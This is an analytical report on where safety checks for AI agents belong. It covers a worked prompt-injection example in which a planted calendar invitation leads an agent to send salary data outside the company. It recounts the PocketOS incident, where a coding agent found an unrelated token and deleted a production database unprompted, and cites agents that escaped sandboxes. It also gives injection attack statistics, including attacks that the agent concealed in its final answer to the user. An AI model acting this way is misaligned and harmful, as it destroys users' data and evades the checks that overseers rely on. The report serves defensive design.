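# Where to put safety controls on AI agents: model providers, tool protocols or executing services

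## How an agent's action travels, and where it can be checked

An AI agent is an AI model that works in a loop, choosing actions and taking them through other software. It can delete a file, send a message or pay a bill, whereas a chatbot returns text for a person to read. The person who asked for the work may never look at the individual steps. In this report, a safety control is a check that can refuse an action before it takes effect, and an enforcement point is any place where software can refuse an action in this way.

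A single agent action usually involves several companies. The model provider trains the model and usually serves it to customers, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do. A tool protocol is a shared format through which agents find and call tools that other people made. The executing service is the system that carries out the action, such as a bank, a shop or a cloud host. A check could be placed at any of these three points, and the companies at each can give reasonable arguments for placing it elsewhere. Those arguments are hard to judge without knowing what each company receives when an agent acts.

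### The path of a tool call

Suppose an office worker types "summarise this week's meetings" into a calendar assistant. The worker's employer is the deployer, the party that put the agent to work and gave it access to accounts and data. The request then travels as follows.

1. The agent application receives the sentence. This is the program that runs the model, passes it information and sends out its tool calls. It adds the deployer's standing instructions and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a format for its inputs, and sends the bundle to the model.
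2. The model, usually on the provider's computers, returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for outside software to do something. Here the tool call is for the week's calendar entries.
3. The agent application reads the tool call and carries it onward. It may contact the calendar directly or go through a tool protocol. The most widely used is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in which, according to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a host application runs clients that connect to servers. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents, often in front of another company's service. The service may run it, or the deployer, or some third party.
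4. The executing service, in this case the calendar host, receives the request together with an access token, a digital key that the service accepts as proof of permission. It checks the token and returns the entries.
5. The agent application hands the entries to the model as fresh text, and the loop continues until the model returns a summary.

The model never accesses the calendar directly. Anthropic tells developers that its model cannot run their code, so "every tool call is a round trip" between the model and the customer's program. A tool call is therefore a proposal that takes effect only when other software acts on it.

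Sometimes, however, the provider runs both the model and the tool. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* distinguishes client tools, which run in the customer's application, from server tools such as web search, which run on Anthropic's infrastructure. A web search has normally finished by the time the application is notified of it, so the application's developer can decide only whether to switch the tool on.

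The provider can also be partly or wholly absent from the path. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, serves Claude to its own customers, and its *Anthropic Claude tool use* describes the same round trip with Amazon's service in the middle. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. A deployer using one can host everything up to the executing service on its own machines, so that no outside company sees the model's output.

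The executing service has little besides the access token to judge a request by. Each token has a scope, the set of actions that it permits. Services commonly issue tokens through OAuth, the web standard for giving one program limited access to an account held elsewhere, such as letting an app read a user's calendar. These scopes are coarse. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, points out that a scope such as permission to send email does not encode the recipient, the limits on content or the task that the user had in mind. A service that receives a valid token can therefore tell that the account holder once agreed to let the program send email, but not whether anybody wanted this particular email.

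### The agent application as a fourth place for controls

A choice between provider, protocol and service leaves out the agent application, the program between them. It determines what text reaches the model and, for client tools, whether a tool call goes any further. Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, argues that the decision to execute a tool call is currently made either in the model, through its training, or in the application, through whatever input checks the developers wrote.

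Several products let developers add a check that runs before an agent acts. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, can run one before it executes a command on the user's machine. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can run one before it uses a tool. LangChain and CrewAI, two software libraries for building agents, have a similar feature. In each case the tool call waits until the check returns an answer. Uchibeke, whose company builds one such check, measured a median delay of 53 milliseconds.

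Uchibeke also offered a $5,000 bounty to people who could talk an agent into breaking its rules. Under a permissive policy, attackers succeeded against the model 74.6% of the time. Under a restrictive policy, a comparable group of attackers made 879 attempts and never succeeded. A check that refuses everything would also stop every attack, which is why Surapani and colleagues want tests of agent security to report wrongly refused tasks alongside attacks stopped. Still, the result illustrates that a fixed spending limit, unlike a model's judgement, works the same way however persuasive the attacker is.

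Uchibeke lists three things that such a check cannot stop: harmful side effects of permitted actions, attacks in the content of permitted messages, and any compromise of the agent application itself, since the check runs only if the application runs it. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* (2026) focuses on the third. NVIDIA calls the agent application a harness and accepts that it is the natural control point, because it holds the loop, the context and the tools. But developers increasingly want harnesses that they can take apart and rebuild, and a layer that anyone can modify offers little protection against its own modification. NVIDIA would therefore give final authority to the environment around the harness. It has a commercial interest in this conclusion, since its product OpenShell provides such an environment, but the argument seems right. Surapani and colleagues note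 that this kind of environment may stop a command that wipes the disk but cannot tell whether an email belongs to the user's task.

The owner of this fourth place varies by product. Anthropic makes Claude Code and OpenAI makes Codex, so in those products the provider can place checks both beside the model and in the program that acts on its output. A developer who builds with LangChain can pair one company's model with another company's tools, and the model provider has little control over what happens after the tool call leaves its servers. NVIDIA observes that deployers increasingly choose models, harnesses and the surrounding infrastructure separately. Asking the provider to check an agent's actions therefore demands much more of a company that sells the whole agent than of one that sells only the model.

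### One planted sentence and four different decisions

Surapani and colleagues use a small example, worked through on paper rather than run as an experiment, to show how much depends on where the check is placed.

The calendar assistant fetches the week's entries. One invitation includes a sentence with an instruction to send the user's salary information to an outside address with "hrupdates" in its name. This is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that an agent reads to make it act against its user's wishes. The model receives the user's instruction and the planted sentence in the same body of text, and nothing guarantees that it will treat the planted sentence only as information. In this example, the model follows the planted instruction and proposes searching the company's personnel system, then sending an email to the outside address.

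Suppose also that the assistant has a token that lets it send email, because the worker sometimes wants it to. Without that token, the email service would reject the request. Withholding permission is the simplest protection available, but people give it up because they want assistants that can do more than one job.

A check beside the model receives the name of the proposed tool and its inputs, such as the address and text of an email to be sent, and can block the call. But it has no record that the address came from an invitation unless another component supplies that history, so it has to judge the email by its address and text alone. It also covers only the calls that pass through it, so it doesn't run if the main agent hands part of the work to a helper agent that contacts the email tool directly.

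Surapani and colleagues may be underrating the provider here. In the round trip Anthropic describes, the application returns each tool's output to the model. The provider's computers therefore receive the invitation, and the provider could scan it for planted instructions. But it would still have to infer what the worker wanted from text. It would not know the employer's rules on salary data, and it would not see a helper agent that runs on another company's model.

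A check can also be placed around the email tool, in a thin layer of software that every use of the tool must go through. This layer reliably has the recipient's address. A rule that permits only colleagues' addresses would stop the salary email, but it would also stop the worker from sending a meeting summary to a client. The layer can't distinguish the theft from the legitimate errand because it has no access to the invitation.

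At the email service, the request arrives with a valid token and an external recipient. Surapani and colleagues conclude that the service must either refuse all such messages or let this one through, unless the request also carries a record of who delegated what to whom. That slightly overstates the problem, because the service could also hold the message and ask the account holder, and it may have facts that nobody upstream has, such as whether this account has ever written to that address before. But the account holder would get the question without the one fact that makes the email suspicious, and people who receive too many such questions start to approve them mechanically. The service's advantage is that all mail sent from the account must go through it, even when a helper agent or a stray script bypasses the orchestrating program.

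The last place for a check is the orchestrating program, the part of the agent application that keeps track of the whole task. The program has recorded that the worker asked for a summary, that a summary requires only reading the calendar, and that the outside address came from an invitation. The check refuses the email because sending it is not part of the task and because text from an outsider may not direct a message to an outside address. It does not need to recognise the planted sentence as malicious. The worker can then confirm the refusal, approve the email once or allow a narrower version.

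This is the best decision of the four, but it depends on two things that nobody yet knows how to do reliably. First, somebody has to turn "summarise this week's meetings" into a list of permitted operations. If a model does this, it writes the rules that will bind it, and a planted sentence might influence those rules too. Second, the program must track which text came from outsiders, even after the model has condensed ten invitations into a paragraph. Surapani and colleagues list this as an open research problem. Even a perfect version would face awkward cases, because many honest invitations ask for something ("please send your slides to the organiser"), and a worker who says "deal with my invitations" wants the agent to comply with some of them.

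Surapani and colleagues conclude from the comparison that a check closer to the model has more of the task's context but less power to enforce a refusal than one closer to the resource. Their own example doesn't fit this pattern exactly, since the orchestrating program has more context than the check right beside the model. They recommend using several layers at once. This is sound engineering advice, but it leaves open which company must build which layer, and a company that expects another to catch the error has less reason to build its own check.

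### Four older ideas about where a check belongs

Versions of this problem are much older than AI agents. Three ideas from computing and one from accident law still shape the debate, and each supports putting controls in a somewhat different place.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the rule of complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The rule favours putting checks in the executing service, because every request for the service's data must pass through it, whichever model or application sent the request. Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted designers to be sceptical of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. A permission that a user clicks once and a web service honours for a year looks very much like such a scheme. They added that the system needs a foolproof way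 to identify the source of every request, which is difficult with agents. On the shared computers of 1975, a supervisor program could tie each request to a particular user's program. When the salary email reaches its host, the token correctly names the worker's account, but the idea of sending the email came from whoever wrote the invitation, so even a perfect identity check would let it out.

The end-to-end argument concerns what to leave out of the middle of a system. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, held that some functions can work completely "only with the knowledge and help of the application" at the end points of a network. Their main example is a file transfer. The network can check each packet of data, but the file may still be damaged on a disk or in a computer's memory, so the receiving program has to compute a checksum, a short number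 derived from the file's contents, and compare it with the original. At M.I.T., programmers trusted the checks on each hop between gateway computers, but a faulty gateway swapped pairs of bytes while copying data internally and corrupted parts of an operating system's source code. The argument favours putting controls in the agent application and the executing service over the tool protocol between them, though it allows for protocol checks that make errors rarer. It fits agents less well than file transfers. A request such as "summarise this week's meetings" has no checksum to compare the result against. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone, so an agent can't always recover from an error by trying again. The file transfer example also assumes that both ends want the same result, while with agents one end may be acting on a stranger's instructions. *A critical review of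 "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, by Moors, makes trust an important criterion for placing a function, and agents surely require that. Reed, Saltzer and Clark, in their later *Active Networking and End-To-End Arguments*, describe such arguments as giving structure to a design problem without solving it.

The third idea takes its name from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in a certain directory to store usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. The compiler also let users name a file for debugging output, and when a user named the billing file, the compiler wrote over it. The user had no right to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to specify that it was using the customer's authority for the debugging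 output and its own for the statistics. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and permits its use, so that customers can hand over only what they are allowed to use. This favours control where authority is passed along, by the deployer that chooses the tokens, the application that attaches one to each call, and a protocol able to carry narrow ones. The calendar assistant is a close parallel, since it too acts for a user with powers that an outsider can borrow. But a programmer could decide in advance which authority each line of the compiler should use, whereas an agent works out its purpose as it runs, partly from the text it reads. An agent with a legitimate capability to send email can still use it to send the wrong email. Surapani and colleagues make the same criticism of any capability as broad as an entire email system.

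The fourth idea comes from the Yale legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should place the cost of an accident on the least-cost avoider, the party able to prevent it most cheaply. Pardolesi and Tassone, in *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, explain that the aim is to keep down the combined cost of injuries, precautions, spreading losses and administering the system. One way to apply this idea is a liability shift, a rule that moves a loss to the party that failed to adopt a security measure. The least-cost avoider can differ from one action to another. For the salary email it looks like the agent application, which can record which text came from the worker and which from the invitation, and can hold back the call. For a large bank transfer, a pause at the bank might cost less than any amount of reasoning earlier in the chain. But somebody has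 to know who the least-cost avoider is. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, in *Least-Cost Avoidance*, analyse accidents that either of two parties could prevent when neither can observe the other's costs. Neither party can predict whom a court will blame, and care by one reduces the prospect of liability for both, so both take too little care. An agent's action can involve four or more such parties, whose costs may change with every new model. Some of them, such as a lone volunteer who maintains an MCP server, could not pay for a serious loss.

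### Four questions to put to any control

The older ideas point to different places, so no single place is likely to be best for every action. They are more useful as a source of questions to ask about a particular control.

The end-to-end argument and the confused deputy both concern missing knowledge. For an agent's action, the relevant facts are the user's task, the origin of the instruction and the action's effect. These facts are rarely available in one place. The application may have the task and the invitation, while the service has the state of the account. A control that lacks one of these facts must rely on a guess or a blunt rule.

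Under the principle of complete mediation, a check counts as a control only if actions cannot bypass it. An action might take a route that the check does not cover, a developer might remove the check, or a user might approve the action without scrutiny. The agent may also find a way around the check by itself. NVIDIA cites reports from the summer of 2026 in which OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each described agents that had gone beyond their intended boundaries, in some cases by exploiting an unexpected path from a laboratory environment to the open internet. Those agents were running with reduced safeguards, but a check on the expected route is still less useful when an agent can look for other routes.

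Calabresi's approach is to identify who can prevent harm cheaply, but that party may gain nothing by doing so. Surapani and colleagues describe this problem for AI agents, where the operators of tool servers would have to build the detailed checks while parties upstream would benefit from better accountability. They compare this with the slow adoption of certificates for secure websites and of methods for verifying who sent an email. Checks also have a cost when they wrongly refuse good actions, because shops lose sales and agent applications lose users.

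Contracts, payment rules and, to a greater extent, the law determine who is liable for the harm, and the liable party may not have been able to see the danger or stop it. That party will need a record of what happened. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (an industry association) and the company Strata, in which only 28% of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible person across all their systems. Figures from such surveys are rough, but an employer that cannot show whether a worker or an invitation prompted an agent to send an email will find it hard to pass the loss to anybody else.

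## The PocketOS database deletion of April 2026

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use to run their bookings and payments. The agent did this with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's cloud host. Unlike the salary email attack in the calendar example, which was hypothetical, this was a real accident and involved no attacker.

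### The event and the evidence for it

Most of the public story comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, where developers test changes before customers see them, when it hit a credential mismatch. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a storage disk. It searched for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a volumeDelete request to Railway's API, which programs use to give Railway instructions.

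The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. The newest copy Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway confirms the central facts. Writing for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the request carried a valid token with access to the whole account, and that the API executed it immediately, as it would have executed a request from any script. Abdelwahab adds that the agent had judged deletion a reasonable step towards fixing an unrelated problem. Railway's servers received only the request, so this claim about the agent's reasoning presumably repeats Crane's account.

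The agent's own explanation is a third kind of evidence, and the weakest. When Crane asked why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had checked nothing, and had broken every rule it was given. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model asked for its reasons will produce a plausible answer from the text in front of it, which may not describe what led to the command. The reply is better evidence of which rules the model had received, since Crane finds them consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own project's. But the rule it quoted at most length forbids destructive commands in git, the program developers use to track versions of their code, so it did not cover the deletion, which was a request to a cloud host.

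The deletion happened on Friday 24 April, though some reports date it to 25 April. Crane's post, published on Saturday 25 April, places the deletion on the previous afternoon and describes 23 April as the day before the deletion. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry also gives 24 April. wowhow's *AI Agent Deleted Startup Database in 9 Seconds* gives 25 April, and Leib's (2026) ABC News report, *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, implies the same date by calling Sunday the day after the incident.

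Crane had the data back by Sunday. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told Leib that his team restored it within 30 minutes of connecting with Crane. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently complete.

### Where something might have stopped the request

Anthropic had some warning that the model might behave like this. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on its safety tests, records an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", though the increase was too small to change the decision to release the model. NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quotes a passage about "aggressive acquisition of authentication tokens" during internal use, which is very close to what happened at PocketOS. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*,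 a critique of Anthropic's testing, complains that the company catalogued this behaviour without looking for its cause, and that its remedy was to change the prompts in Claude Code. Those changes do not affect Cursor, the tool Crane was using.

Anthropic could in principle have blocked the command with a filter that reacted to the word volumeDelete, since the command left the model as text. But the text identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. The information about whether that volume held test data or a business's real data was in Railway's records.

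Cursor was the last software to handle the command before it left the machine. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation on guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments, and mentions Plan Mode, which restricts the agent to reading until the user approves a plan. He does not say which he had switched on. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor, so it is not known what Cursor's safeguards did that afternoon. The agent sent its request with curl, a common program for contacting web addresses. A rule requiring approval for every use of curl might well have failed, because a developer would soon stop reading the prompts. However, Cursor was better placed than any other company to notice that its agent had gone looking for a credential in a file unrelated to its task.

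The token's permissions should have been the next safeguard. Crane says he created the token to add and remove web domains and had no idea it could delete a disk. Railway also offered tokens for a single workspace or a single project, and a project token can be confined to one environment. A token confined to staging could not have deleted a production volume. Crane is therefore partly wrong to conclude that Railway's tokens cannot be limited by operation, environment or resource.

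Crane is right about operations, however. As of December 2026, Railway's documentation page *Public API* still describes tokens that are limited by where they work but not by which operations they can perform there. If the domains belonged to PocketOS's live services, as seems likely, even the narrowest suitable token would probably have given access to the live database too. Other hosts divide permissions differently. Akamai's *Delete a volume*, from the documentation for its Linode cloud service, lists a specific permission for volumes, so a token without it cannot delete a disk.

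A customer who deleted a volume through Railway's dashboard, the website for human users, had 48 hours to change their mind, but the same deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway had evidently anticipated accidental deletions but protected only dashboard users from them. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026) describes deleting the wrong production volume with the same API request on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS accident, and mentions no agent. A Railway employee replied that the API "bypasses this safeguard".

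A safety check in the tool protocol would not have prevented the deletion, because the agent sent its request from a command line directly to Railway's API. Crane devotes much of his post to Railway's MCP server, which the company had launched a week earlier, and warns other customers against connecting it to production, but his agent never used it. Saltzer and Schroeder's rule of complete mediation requires a check that no request can avoid, and for this request the only place to put one was the API.

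### What Railway changed

Within days, Railway gave deletions through the API the same 48-hour delay as those through the dashboard. Railway's *Changelog #0288* explains that "One curl shouldn't be enough to wipe a production database". Abdelwahab adds that Railway now delays the deletion of backups too, and promises to review the page where customers create tokens, because the page had not made the right choice obvious.

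Unlike the checks in the calendar example, reversible deletion works without information about the user's task. Railway's API accepts the request, delays the deletion, and emails the account holder a link that restores the volume. No one has to approve the deletion in advance, so the protection doesn't depend on a developer reading a prompt carefully.

Railway's protection covers deleted volumes, but not data deleted inside a running database. docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, lost a business's data in this second way and asked for the same rescue as PocketOS. The reply was that the safeguards did not apply because the volume itself was intact. The customer accepted this but thought that Railway's post about PocketOS had given too generous an impression. An agent that finds a database password instead of a Railway token can therefore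 do much the same damage as before. Wiping a volume is another exception, and as of December 2026 Railway's *Backups* still warns that doing so deletes all the backups. The 48-hour limit is also somewhat hard on small companies, since 48 hours from a Friday afternoon ends on Sunday.

PocketOS did not benefit from the new delay. Its data seems to have been restored from off-site "disaster backups" that Railway keeps in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre. It would be unwise for customers to count on these backups. antjanlaban had asked for an off-site copy, and the employee's reply did not offer one.

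The deletion delay causes small problems for ordinary scripts and users. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon reported deleting a volume repeatedly. Each time the API returned a success message, but the volume stayed on the list because it was in its 48-hour window. A script that confirms a deletion by checking that the volume is gone would wrongly report a failure. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a user on the free plan could not install a replacement service because the old volume still counted towards the storage limit, and learned that customers cannot force the deletion. These problems are real but much smaller than PocketOS's loss of three months of bookings. meirelon's volume, for example, cost about two cents a month.

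DataCrunch's *Deleting storage* describes a 96-hour deletion delay that a program can skip by marking its request as permanent. This suits a script whose author has thought about the deletion in advance, but it is less safe with agents, because an agent trying to free up space can read the same documentation and mark its request the same way. A better compromise would allow permanent deletion only for tokens with a special permission, but Railway's tokens don't support one.

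### Whether fixed tools can keep an agent in line

Railway also responded by steering agents towards its MCP server. Abdelwahab writes that the server has a set of predefined tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue."

This claim was doubtful on the day he made it. De Arkland's *Better Rails for Agents*, Railway's launch post for the server, lists seven tools. Most are narrow, such as the one that lists a customer's projects, but railway-agent accepts a request in ordinary language and passes it to Railway's own AI agent. According to Railway's documentation from May 2026, that agent has "a much broader set of tools internally". Railway's *Changelog #0286* (2026) had called railway-agent a "natural-language escape hatch". Because the fixed list of tools included access to another agent, it did not confine the agents using it very tightly.

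Abdelwahab's reply is that Railway's agent stages destructive changes, meaning it prepares them and waits for the user to review them. But another of the seven tools, accept-deploy, commits staged changes, so an outside agent could in principle request a destructive change through one tool and approve it through the other. Railway marks both tools as destructive, and an agent application that respects the marks will ask its user first, but Railway cannot make an application respect them. This sequence is inferred from Railway's descriptions rather than taken from a reported accident, but a claim of impossibility still has to account for it.

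Railway deliberately left deletion tools out of its first MCP server, reasoning sensibly that an agent cannot call a tool that does not exist. By December 2026, the list had grown to include tools that delete backups and reset database passwords. A version that runs on the customer's own machine can delete an entire volume after the caller receives a preview and repeats the request with a confirmation, which an agent can presumably supply by itself. Railway advises customers to keep the server away from critical environments where possible, which is good advice but hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing can go wrong.

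Connecting to the server through OAuth has advantages. The customer chooses which projects the agent can reach, the token expires quickly, and no token needs to be stored in a file. If PocketOS had connected only this way, its agent would have had no stored token to find. The lack of a stored token, rather than the list of tools, would have protected the database, but only until somebody saved a token on the same machine.

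### Who should have prevented it

The case against Crane is that he left a powerful token where his agent could read it and had no recent copy of his data outside Railway. genxjamerican (2026), in *AI Can't Be Accountable, So We Must Be*, thinks that Crane's post gets much right but omits his own part in the incident. Margin of Safety's *Identity Segmentation and the Agent Permission Problem* traces the underlying fault to the agent having the same local access as its owner. Crane can answer that he believed the token worked only for domains, and Railway concedes that its design encouraged this mistake. That is a better excuse for leaving the token exposed than for having no recent backup outside Railway. Crane himself quotes the line in Railway's documentation about wiping a volume, and keeping a copy elsewhere required no knowledge of AI.

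Cursor is harder to judge without its account of the incident. It advertised protection against this kind of accident and was best placed to see what its agent was doing. The complaint against it is serious if those protections were on, but much weaker if Crane had turned them off.

Anthropic's defenders can borrow an argument from the Identity Defined Security Alliance's *Claude Didn't Go Rogue. Permissions Did*, which says that a human developer with the same token and intent could have done the same damage, and that controls are unreliable if they depend on the actor noticing the danger. The Alliance promotes identity and access controls, so it was likely to blame permissions, but its second point seems right. A well-behaved model is not enough. The model's behaviour still matters, though, because an agent that had stopped at the credential mismatch and asked a question would have prevented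 the deletion. Nobody can tell from one accident how often agents do stop and ask, and cases in which they do get less attention than Crane's post, which had 6.8 million views by 29 April.

Cooper told Leib in Railway's defence that a "rogue customer AI" had used a fully permissioned token on an old part of the API. The API had kept its contract, which scripts relied on. But Railway had long treated the same action as too dangerous to perform immediately from its own dashboard, which weakens this defence. Railway could also tell a production volume from a staging one, and it closed the gap between the API and the dashboard within days. It therefore looks like Calabresi's least-cost avoider for this accident. Yet the losses fell first on PocketOS and the rental firms. Crane contacted lawyers, though whether the law makes anyone pay for lost data is a separate question.

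The executing service is not always the best place for a control. Railway could fix its problem easily because a host can keep a deleted disk for two days, but an email provider cannot retrieve a message that a stranger has already read.

Still, of the available repairs, only a change at the service protects users of every model. Better training at Anthropic helps Claude users, and a better check in Cursor helps Cursor users. Railway's delay applies equally to a Claude agent, an open-weight model and an engineer who enters the wrong volume number, but it covers only Railway. Akamai's documentation warns that deleting a Linode volume cannot be undone, so a customer there whose agent held a token with permission to delete volumes could still lose one to a single request.

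## Model providers' defences against planted instructions in browser agents

Unlike deletions on Railway, which can now be reversed, many actions on the web are permanent, so more depends on stopping the agent from attempting harmful ones. Model providers have put a lot of work into this. Their hardest case is browser agents, such as Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which read pages, click and type as a person does.

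PocketOS's agent went wrong without anyone planting instructions for it. A browser agent faces that added risk, because anyone who can publish a page, buy an advertisement or write a product review can put text in front of it. It reads that text while logged in to the user's accounts, usually with the user's full authority, whereas the calendar assistant's token had a limited scope. A browser agent's actions are also harder to check. A tool call to send an email names the recipient, but a click specifies only a position on the screen, so the system checking it has to determine what the button there does.

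Anthropic points out in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 that an attacker can send the same planted instruction to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises those inboxes, so attackers don't need to pick a victim.

### From training to site restrictions

The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), treats language models' inability to tell instructions from other text as a fundamental limitation. Providers try to work around it by training the model to rank instructions by their source. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI describe the method in *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024). The developer's instructions come first, then the user's, and text from web pages and tools comes last. The researchers generated examples in which low-ranking text contained a conflicting instruction, and trained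 the model to respond as if it had never read that instruction.

Providers can also train on attacks that worked in their own tests. In December 2025, after its testers discovered a new class of attack, OpenAI gave Atlas a model trained this way, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025). Either way, the model learns a strong tendency to ignore planted instructions, but no separate mechanism enforces it.

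The next defence is screening. Anthropic uses "prompt injection probes" to inspect the results of each tool call before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. In a setting called auto mode, it adds a classifier (a model trained to sort inputs into categories) that examines each action the agent proposes and blocks the dangerous ones. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's spotlighting technique, which isolates untrusted text from the rest of what the model reads.

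An agent can also stop and ask its user before a sensitive action, such as a purchase. If the model decides when to ask, an attacker who has manipulated it into making the purchase may also have made it skip the question. A check in the application's own code doesn't have this weakness. OpenAI described such a check in ChatGPT in March 2026, according to *OpenAI Reveals How ChatGPT Now Fights Prompt Injection Attacks* (Lang, 2026). Before the agent sends data to an outside party, the application asks the user to confirm or blocks the transfer.

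But users get tired of answering permission prompts, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its programming agent approved 93% of these prompts. Most of the requests were presumably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove that users had stopped reading them, but it does show that they get little practice at refusing. Approval fatigue was Anthropic's main reason for handing many of these decisions to a classifier.

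The bluntest defence is to block the agent from certain websites. When Anthropic began testing Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it blocked categories of sites, including financial services, and let users grant access one site at a time. Such a block does not depend on the model's judgement, but it does not protect the agent on the sites it can still visit. These are likely to include the user's webmail, which few users would want to block and which contains a lot of text from strangers.

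A provider that sells only the model can still train it to resist planted instructions, and that training applies wherever the model is used. The provider can also screen text if the model runs on its servers, though it may know little about the product using the model. Confirmation prompts and site restrictions require control of the agent application, because only the application can show the user a prompt or block a page. Anthropic and OpenAI have that control in their own products, but not in other companies' browsers such as Perplexity's Comet, whose makers have to build these defences themselves.

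### What attackers achieved in tests

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public competition with $40,000 in prizes, in which 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks against 13 models. An attack succeeded if the agent took a specified harmful action and, in most scenarios, also concealed it in its final answer to the user. Attackers could read the agent's replies and try again.

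Attacks sometimes succeeded against every model, with success rates from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Opus 4.5 still followed planted instructions in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. Concealing the attack weakens any defence that relies on the user, since a person who reads only the agent's reassuring summary has no reason to object.

The competition was independent of any single provider, but several AI companies sponsored it alongside the UK AI Security Institute, and staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the co-authors. The conditions favoured the attackers, who could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. Most of the models ran with their step-by-step reasoning switched off. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn with the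 agent.

Training appears to matter, because models with similar scores on a test of scientific knowledge differed widely in robustness, and the relation between score and robustness was weak and statistically insignificant. The competition gives limited support to the idea that browser agents are the most vulnerable kind. Attacks succeeded in 3.13% of attempts against agents that operated a screen and 4.82% against agents that called tools, though the screen figure for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 16.2%. Browser agents differ mainly in their exposure to strangers and the authority they carry.

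Those models date from 2025. Anthropic has published much newer figures for Fable 5.1, including a test of 110 browser scenarios run in its Claude Cowork product. Red-teamers, people hired to attack a system to test it, had developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. Of 1,100 attempts, 29 succeeded without safeguards and none succeeded with auto mode on.

| Test | Attempts | Did attackers adapt? | Success without safeguards | Success with safeguards |
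|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues, 13 models | About 272,000 | Yes, after reading replies | 0.5% to 8.5% | No separate figure |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 in a browser | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | Not to this model | 2.64% | 0% |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 operating a screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Yes, to the scenarios | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Anthropic, Fable 5.1 writing code | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | To the scenarios, using earlier models | 9.26% | 2.05% |
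| Anthropic, the same with a stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | To the scenarios, with longer training | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The coding figures look much worse than the browser ones because of how Fable 5.1's separate filter against misuse for hacking works. When the filter is triggered, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the stronger coding test, all the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to one. This comparison probably overstates Fable 5.1's advantage, because the attacks that triggered the filter may have been the more dangerous ones. Still, the filter passed requests to a model that is more vulnerable to planted instructions. In the browser test, too, sessions that fell back to an older model made up about 16% of attempts but 21 of the 29 successful attacks.

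The zero success rate in the browser test also calls for some caution. If 1,100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.27%, at 95% confidence. But attempts within one scenario are not independent. If we count scenarios instead, up to about 2.7% of similar situations could have a weakness. Neither calculation accounts for attackers who study auto mode and design new attacks for it.

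Adding new attacks to a benchmark can raise the measured success rate. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and later coverage report results from a benchmark that Anthropic uses in its system cards, made by the security firm Gray Swan. When Claude Opus 5 came out, The Decoder reported that attackers succeeded against it 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. Gray Swan then added 670 attacks and nine scenarios, and the figure for Opus 5 in the Fable 5.1 system card was 4.8%. Fable 5.1 scored 1.0% on the enlarged benchmark. The best model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored 9.2%, and most of the others scored between 24% and 53%.

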